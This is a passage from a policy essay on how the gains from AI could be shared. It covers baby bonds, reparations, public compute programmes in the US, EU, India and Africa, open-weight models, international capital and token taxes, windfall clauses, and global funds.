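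Governments can also give capital to children, who have time for it to grow. A 2025 American law created investment accounts for children and a federal deposit of $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Families and others may add up to $5,000 a year. At a 5% return, an account with only the federal deposit would hold about $2,400 after 18 years, and one that also received $5,000 every year would hold about $143,000. Because white families have more money to put in, the accounts could widen the racial wealth gap.

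Baby bonds avoid this by giving more to children from poorer families. The economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity proposed them in 2010. The economist Naomi Zewde estimated what young adults would have owned in 2015 if the government had set up an account for each of them at birth, with amounts ranging from about $200 for the richest families to $50,000 for the poorest. The actual median wealth was about $46,000 for young white adults and $2,900 for young Black adults, a ratio of 16. With baby bonds, the medians would have been about $79,000 and $58,000, a ratio of 1.4.

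That is a very large effect for a policy that ignores race, but it applies to medians among people aged 18 to 25. The ratio of averages would fall much less because a few white families own so much. Zewde's calculation also leaves out changes in behaviour, such as parents saving less because their children will receive a bond.

Connecticut has the first baby bond programme in the United States. It invests $3,200 for each child born since July 2023 whose birth the state's public health insurance covered, and the child can later use the money for education, a home, a business or retirement. Governments can end such schemes before they have much effect. Britain began giving every newborn at least £250 in 2005, and a new government stopped the payments within six years. Baby bonds also take a long time to pay out, so a child born in 2027 would receive nothing until 2045, by which time the parents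 might already have lost their wages.

### Payments based on race or ancestry

An equal levy can close the racial gap only if it takes all wealth, and even a 50% levy leaves a ratio of 1.8. Payments to the poorer group alone need far less money. In the example, moving about 11% of the richer group's wealth would make the averages equal. Derenoncourt and colleagues calculate from actual data that paying each Black American $166,460, or about $7.1 trillion in all, would close the gap in average wealth. A 9% tax on white wealth or a 44% tax on the wealth of the richest 0.1% of Americans of any race would raise that sum. Sanders's fund is about the same size, but it would reduce the ratio only slightly because everyone would share it.

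The best-known detailed plan, in William Darity and Kirsten Mullen's 2020 book on reparations for slavery, proposes about $267,000 for each American descendant of enslaved people. Derenoncourt and colleagues estimate that this would cut the overall white-to-Black wealth ratio to 1.4, but that the gap would then grow by 30% within 30 years if current differences in saving, income growth and capital gains continued.

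The evidence from past transfers is mixed. In 1832 Georgia held a lottery for land it had taken from the Cherokee Nation, and nearly all adult white men in the state could enter. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found that winners were still richer 18 years later, but their sons were no wealthier or better educated than the losers' sons.

The Cherokee Nation, which the United States had forced west to what is now Oklahoma, later provided the opposite example. Some Cherokee citizens had enslaved Black people, and an 1866 treaty gave those freed people the right to claim land in the Nation. Melinda Miller compared them with freed people in the rest of the South, who received almost no land. The racial wealth gap became smaller in the Nation, and the next generation had more schooling. Black farmers there were also more likely to plant fruit trees, which take years to bear fruit,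 probably because they trusted that they would keep the land.

Besides having land, freed families in the Nation lived under a different government from those elsewhere, and land there was plentiful. Miller's study is still the closest thing to a test of the land grants that Congress considered and abandoned after the Civil War. An older theoretical study by Stephen DeCanio suggests that such grants would have helped a great deal but would have raised Black wealth per person to at most half the white level.

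American law makes it difficult to target payments by race. Since 1989 the Supreme Court has required state and local governments that favour a racial group to show that they are remedying specific discrimination, and later applied similarly strict standards to Congress. In 2021 Congress set aside about $4 billion to pay off the debts of farmers from minority groups. White farmers sued, judges froze the payments and Congress repealed the programme the next year. Darity and Mullen's plan bases eligibility on descent from enslaved people, but it could face the same legal obstacle, because the Court ruled in 2000, in a case about voting in Hawaii, that ancestry can be a stand-in for race.

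Payments to identifiable victims have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. In 1988 Congress awarded $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had imprisoned during the Second World War, and a federal appeals court upheld the law. Evanston, Illinois, has similarly given $25,000 housing grants to Black residents who lived there between 1919 and 1969, when the city allowed housing discrimination, and to their descendants. Opponents of the program sued in 2024.

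Universal measures face fewer legal obstacles and have more potential supporters. Based on the 2025 wealth figures, a 20% levy would cost the median white family about $66,000, but an equal share of the proceeds would pay it more than $200,000. Most white families and nearly all Black families would therefore gain.

### Depending on the state

People who live on public payments depend on whoever controls the budget. In 2016, Alaska's governor halved the dividend, from about $2,050 to $1,022, to help cover a budget deficit. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that residents had no automatic right to the money and that legislators must approve it each year. Alaskans kept their jobs and could vote the governor out. In a country where people no longer earned wages, the same cut would halve many people's income.

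Wage earners depend on their employers, but they can look for another job more easily than people who live on a national dividend can find another country to support them.

Shares in people's own names would offer more protection from the government but less from buyers. When the United States broke up the Cherokee Nation's common land in the early 1900s, freed people and their descendants received individual plots. Within a few years Congress lifted the restrictions on selling the plots, and many families soon lost their land through poor bargains or fraud.

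In 1971, Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by giving 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new companies, whose shares went to Alaska Natives. The law barred them from selling the shares for 20 years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each company's shareholders vote to lift it. The companies still belong overwhelmingly to Alaska Natives and their descendants.

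## Public compute, open models and sharing across borders

Wealth funds and capital grants would give people income from AI. Public computing power and freely available models would help more people use AI to learn, start businesses or do more valuable work, but using it does not give them a share of the profits. Most of these schemes also serve one country or bloc, so sharing with poorer countries needs other tools, mainly taxes and international funds.

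### How public compute works

Public compute is computing power for AI that a government owns or pays for and allots to users who could not buy it. The EU and its member states jointly own supercomputers. India's government takes bids from private cloud companies and pays part of the bill when approved users rent their chips. The United States pools time on university and national laboratory machines with time that companies donate.

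In Europe, applicants for public compute choose a level of access. Beginners can get a small allotment within two working days. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, offers up to 50,000 chip-hours over at most three months through its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, and decides on applications within four working days. Larger projects go through a review. Small AI companies and startups pay nothing, while other companies pay for what they use, according to *Access calls for AI Factories* from LUMI, a supercomputing centre in Finland.

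Researchers and educators at American institutions submit proposals for computing time through the NAIRR program, and reviewers decide on each month's batch by the end of the month. Successful projects get computing time for a year, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Some users also receive credits for commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*.

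The size of an allotment limits what people can build. Using 50,000 chip-hours in three months means running about 23 chips continuously, which is enough to adapt an existing model to a new language or task. Training a large model from scratch takes far more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 56 times as much, for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024.

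### The schemes in late 2026

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that NSF will spend $35 million over five years on a centre to run the permanent version. The money will pay for coordination, training and support, not a large stock of new chips. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026), so the resource depends partly on donations from the companies that dominate the industry. One donor, Voltage Park, gave a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 114 chips running for a year. In August, NSF announced $100 million for state and regional computing centres.

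California's CalCompute has not been built. A 2025 state law called for a publicly owned cloud platform, preferably at the University of California, but the provision takes effect only once the legislature provides money, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state left the project out of its budget in May. An independent group then set up the planning consortium itself and expects to report by 1 January 2027. In November a state agency recommended public ownership, funded by a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to independent safety checkers. Meanwhile, California has negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for its agencies. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some colleges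 are building alternatives to commercial chatbots while still buying from the chatbot companies.

The EU is setting up 19 "AI factories" around its public supercomputers, the largest of which has about 25,000 advanced chips. It also plans up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Private companies will lead these, and governments will buy time on them as early customers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Most of the public money would come from the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028.

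Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* puts public funding at up to €10 billion and expected private investment at €20 billion or more. Four sites would start with at least 25,000 chips each and grow to 75,000, while three larger sites would start with at least 40,000 each and grow to 100,000. Bids for the larger sites were due on 3 December 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the smaller ones to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets.

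India has set aside more than ₹100 billion (about $1.1 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission, according to Business Standard. In March the government told parliament that the scheme had 38,231 chips and had approved 190 projects, Lokmat Times (2026) reported. Of these projects, it said 78 were with government bodies and 46 with startups and small firms. Officials advertise a price of about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. According to the independent website veda.ng, this price applies to less powerful chips, and the more powerful H100 costs about ₹153. The site also cites a report in *The Economic Times* that only 38% of the chips that companies had committed were assigned to users.

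Africa has much less compute. A 2024 survey by UNDP and Zindi, a network of African data scientists, found that only 5% of the continent's AI specialists had the computing power they needed. The largest announced project is private. Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre group, said in 2025 that it would install about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and 12,000 across five countries within a few years. Governments meeting in Kigali that year backed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, but the sum was a target to be raised from public, private and charitable sources, not an agreed budget.

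### Public and private capacity

The table compares the schemes. The gigafactory figures assume that companies build all seven sites at the minimum size.

| Scheme | Chips | Main users | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | About 5,000 | Researchers and educators | Running |
| CalCompute | None | Public-interest projects | No state funding |
| EU AI factories | 25,000 in the largest | Scientists, startups, small firms | Open, with more sites planned |
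| EU gigafactories | 220,000, then 600,000 | Public bodies and companies | Choosing builders |
| IndiaAI | 38,231 | Public bodies, startups, universities | Running |
| Cassava | 12,000 planned | Paying customers | Private project |

The American figure comes from California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the state scheme, and is given as the equivalent number of H100 chips. The other rows mix chips of different power, so the comparison is rough.

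In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would end that year with more than 1.3 million AI chips. India's national scheme has about 3% as many chips as Meta planned to have by the end of 2025, and the US pool has about 0.4%. All seven gigafactories together would have less than half as many, probably no earlier than the end of the decade, and public users would get only part of the computing time.

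Public compute can still be useful when there is less of it than private companies have. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open models of 2024. India's whole pool could supply that many hours in about five weeks, though many of its chips are slower than Meta's. A country could therefore train a capable model of its own, a few years behind the leaders, by using its chips for one project instead of dividing them among hundreds of users.

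### Who owns what subsidised users build

Free computing time usually enriches the owners of whatever it helps to create. Suppose a government gives a startup $1 million of computing time and the company later becomes worth $100 million. The founders and investors own all of it, and the public gets back only the taxes they pay. If the government had instead exchanged the computing time for shares when the company was valued at $10 million, its 10% stake would now be worth $10 million.

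Subsidies can also be very concentrated. India normally covers 40% of the cost of computing time, but Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that it covers the full cost for companies building large general-purpose models. According to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, nearly ₹1 billion of the first ₹1.1 billion or so paid out went to one startup, Sarvam. Concentrating subsidies may be the only way to build a competitive Indian model, but it also means that public money strengthens a few private firms.

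Part of the money also goes abroad. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. If Growiec and his co-authors are right that hardware will eventually earn nearly all income, renting chips for citizens would not change who owns them. Governments would have to own the chips, as the California law intends.

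Public compute could narrow a racial gap if people with ideas but little money used it to start firms. But applicants need a project, technical skills and time to write a proposal, and the American scheme mainly serves people who already work or study at a university. A universal stake in the chips would not depend on any of this.

### A share of compute for everyone

In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model. They could use their share, donate it to a cause such as cancer research, or sell it each year and live on the proceeds.

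Today's public computing pools are too small to give each person much. If India's 38,231 chips ran nonstop and every Indian received an equal share, each person would get about 14 minutes of chip time a year, worth ₹15 at the advertised price. The proposal makes sense only if it includes a claim on private data centres, which would make it a form of universal basic capital.

If people received a right to computing time, it would need to be a fixed percentage of total capacity. A fixed number of chip-hours would soon lose most of its value, because new chips do the same work for less money. People would also need protection from selling the right permanently, which is how many Russians lost their shares in state companies. The AI Futures Project's plan to sell permits for chips and robots and pay everyone a dividend would give people money without requiring them to find a buyer for computing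 time.

### What open-weight models change

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, given the hardware. A hospital in Ghana could adapt one to local languages and run it on its own machines, so patients' records would stay there and no foreign company could raise the price or cut off the service.

Open models also limit what other AI companies can charge, because anyone with enough chips can offer the same model. In the earlier example, a Brazilian accounting firm replaced $100 of local staff time with a foreign AI agent that cost $80. If several companies hosted an equally good open model, competition might push the price down to $10. If the staff found no other work, Brazil would then lose $10 of national income instead of $80, even if the whole payment went abroad. But the firm's owners would keep $90 that used to be wages, so open models can protect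 a country's income while increasing inequality among its people.

Open models still need hardware. Kimi K2, which China's Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even compressed, these take up about 500 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of six H100 chips. Renting eight such chips in India would cost about ₹1,200 an hour at the price above, which a university can afford but most households cannot. Smaller models can run on a laptop but are less capable. Public compute and open models therefore work best together, because public compute provides the machines needed to run the models.

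### Who makes open models, and how far behind they are

The best open models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. France's Mistral also publishes open models.

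A three-month lag matters more the faster the leaders are moving. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model three months behind can do tasks a little over half as long, and one six months behind can do tasks about a third as long. Under Comin and Mestieri's formula, a three-month delay lowers a country's income by about 0.5% when technology advances by 2% a year, and by about 7% when it advances by 30%.

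Companies can also stop releasing open models. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta, then the best-known American maker of such models, would have to be careful about what it released. People could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind newer ones every month.

Governments may add restrictions on open models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open models a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. These measures would mainly affect users in the United States. A worldwide ban on publishing powerful models would hurt poorer countries much more.

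The argument for such a ban is the risk of misuse, since nobody can recall a published model and users can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Defenders have that long to fix weaknesses before anyone can use the same abilities without supervision. A shorter gap helps poorer users but gives defenders less time.

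### Why faster growth makes capital harder to tax

Open models and public compute spread the use of AI, but sharing the income from AI usually requires a tax, and owners can avoid taxes by investing somewhere else. Most equipment cannot be moved, but when it wears out, owners can put its replacement in another country.

Trammell and Patel explain why this would happen faster after full automation. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. The table shows how long it takes for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one, assuming the investor reinvests the entire return after depreciation.

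| Yearly return | If equipment never wears out | If it loses 10% of its value a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

In an economy where robot factories double every year, a government has months to notice the loss and respond, compared with years in an ordinary economy.

Trammell and Patel give two other reasons. Robot factories would not have to be near skilled workers, and new technology might let owners put productive equipment in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax it.

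Tax havens would become harder to punish. Today's havens have small economies, so large countries can threaten them with sanctions with little harm to themselves. A haven that outgrew the rest of the world by attracting capital could ignore such threats.

### A coordinated tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that countries would need to agree on a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. If every country charged the same rates, moving abroad would bring no tax advantage. They acknowledge that one country breaking the agreement could undermine it, and offer only the "tenuous hope" that AI might help governments monitor one another and make credible promises to punish cheating.

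Taxing owners where they live would weaken the incentive to move capital, because an American would owe the same tax on a factory in Dubai as on one in Texas. The United States already taxes its citizens on income from anywhere. Hiding wealth has also become harder. More than 100 governments now automatically exchange information about foreign bank accounts, and the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years. Owners could still emigrate, so a country would need a tax on leaving or an agreement with the places they go. Cooperation therefore seems difficult but less hopeless than Trammell and Patel imply.

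A global tax would not by itself help poor countries. If each government kept what it collected from its own residents, the tax would narrow gaps within the United States and within Nigeria, but not the gap between the two countries. Suppose 15% of the world's people live in countries with $200,000 of capital per person, and 85% in countries with $10,000. A 2% yearly tax on that capital, shared equally worldwide, would give each person $770. After paying the tax, people in the poor countries would gain $570 on average, while people in the rich countries would lose $3,230.

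With a 20% return and no wages, that loss is about 8% of the rich countries' income. In 2024 they gave 0.33% of their income in aid. Their voters would have to accept transfers about 24 times as large to people who cannot vote in their elections.

### International tax talks in 2026

Actual negotiations are about much smaller sums. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan to tax large multinational companies at 15% or more wherever they report their profits. In January 2026 the countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the plan's main cross-border charges. A country where such a group operates can still top up the tax on the group's local profits to 15%.

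That right would be valuable to a country full of foreign-owned robot factories. In the earlier GDP example, foreign owners took 216 of the 300 in output, leaving national income at 84, slightly below where it started. The 15% rule exempts profit equal to a small percentage of the value of a company's equipment. If the factories earned 20% a year and the exemption were 5%, the tax would raise about 24, bringing national income to 108. A 15% tax could not share the gains equally, but it would turn the country's loss into a gain if the factories stayed.

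A separate part of the 2021 plan, now stalled, would have let countries tax some of the profits that companies earn from customers there. Developing countries have turned to the United Nations instead, where governments are negotiating a framework convention on tax and a protocol on income from cross-border services. That protocol could cover payments for AI. The United States walked out in February 2025, and negotiators are due to finish the texts in 2027.

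Talks on taxing the very rich have produced only promises. Brazil put forward economist Gabriel Zucman's proposal that billionaires pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, which would raise $200 to 250 billion from about 3,000 people. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed in November 2024 only to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively.

### Taxing AI where people use it

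A country without chips or AI companies could still tax its residents' use of AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose studying a "token tax". Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies often bill by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a Kenyan user $1 for tokens would owe Kenya 10 cents even if its chips were in Virginia, so companies could not avoid the tax by moving their data centres to a tax haven.

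The company running the model could under-report. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make the cloud company that supplies the computing power check the count, in stages:

1. It compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. Norway similarly sets standard prices when it taxes oil.
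3. As a last resort, outside auditors inspect how the model produced its answers.

They admit that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so a token tax today would need the last and most intrusive stage. The same sentence also often takes more tokens in the languages of poorer countries, so a fair tax would need separate rates for different languages.

Their proposal covers only final consumption, so the Brazilian accounting firm would pay no token tax on its AI agent, which is a business purchase. Brazil could still tax the firm's sales or profits, but the payment to the foreign supplier, which is the part most likely to escape tax, would go untaxed. Extending the token tax to businesses would tax that payment too, but it would discourage firms from using AI.

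Open models create another loophole in a token tax, since a company that runs one on its own machines has no bill for a government to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips. A token tax would depend more on such a register as open models improve.

Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax could at first reduce inequality more than a capital tax, but would not reduce it in the long run. A country could use the revenue during the transition to buy assets that keep their value, such as shares in hardware companies.

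Retaliation may be the larger obstacle. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think a regional group of countries would be harder to bully. But Kenya already taxes foreign digital companies at about 3% of their local sales, so even one country can collect some revenue.

### Windfall clauses and global funds

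AI companies could also promise in advance to share extreme profits, under a "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2020. In their example, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion, or about $30 per person worldwide if divided equally. A company with a profit of $240 billion would owe only $1.2 billion.

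A clause like this costs companies almost nothing to sign now, which makes agreement easier, but it is weaker once there are large profits to share. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025, before any investor had reached it, and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead. A binding contract could be harder to drop than a company's own rules, but poor countries would have to enforce it in a foreign court. The clause would also miss the largest profits if they went to chip makers that had not signed.

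Windfall payments, taxes or aid could finance a global fund. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries use AI. That is less than 50 cents per person in those countries. It could buy about 100,000 advanced chips, but not the buildings and electricity to run them, so it would widen access in only a few places.

A fund that bought productive assets could change ownership too. Suppose rich countries put $50 billion a year, about a quarter of what they gave in aid in 2024, into shares held for the seven billion people in developing countries. After 20 years at a 5% return, each person's stake would be worth about $240 and bring in $12 a year. At a 20% return, which is plausible in Trammell and Patel's scenario, it would be worth about $1,300 and bring in about $270 a year. In that case private fortunes would also have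 grown at 20%, so the fund would give people an income but leave most of the gap between countries in place.
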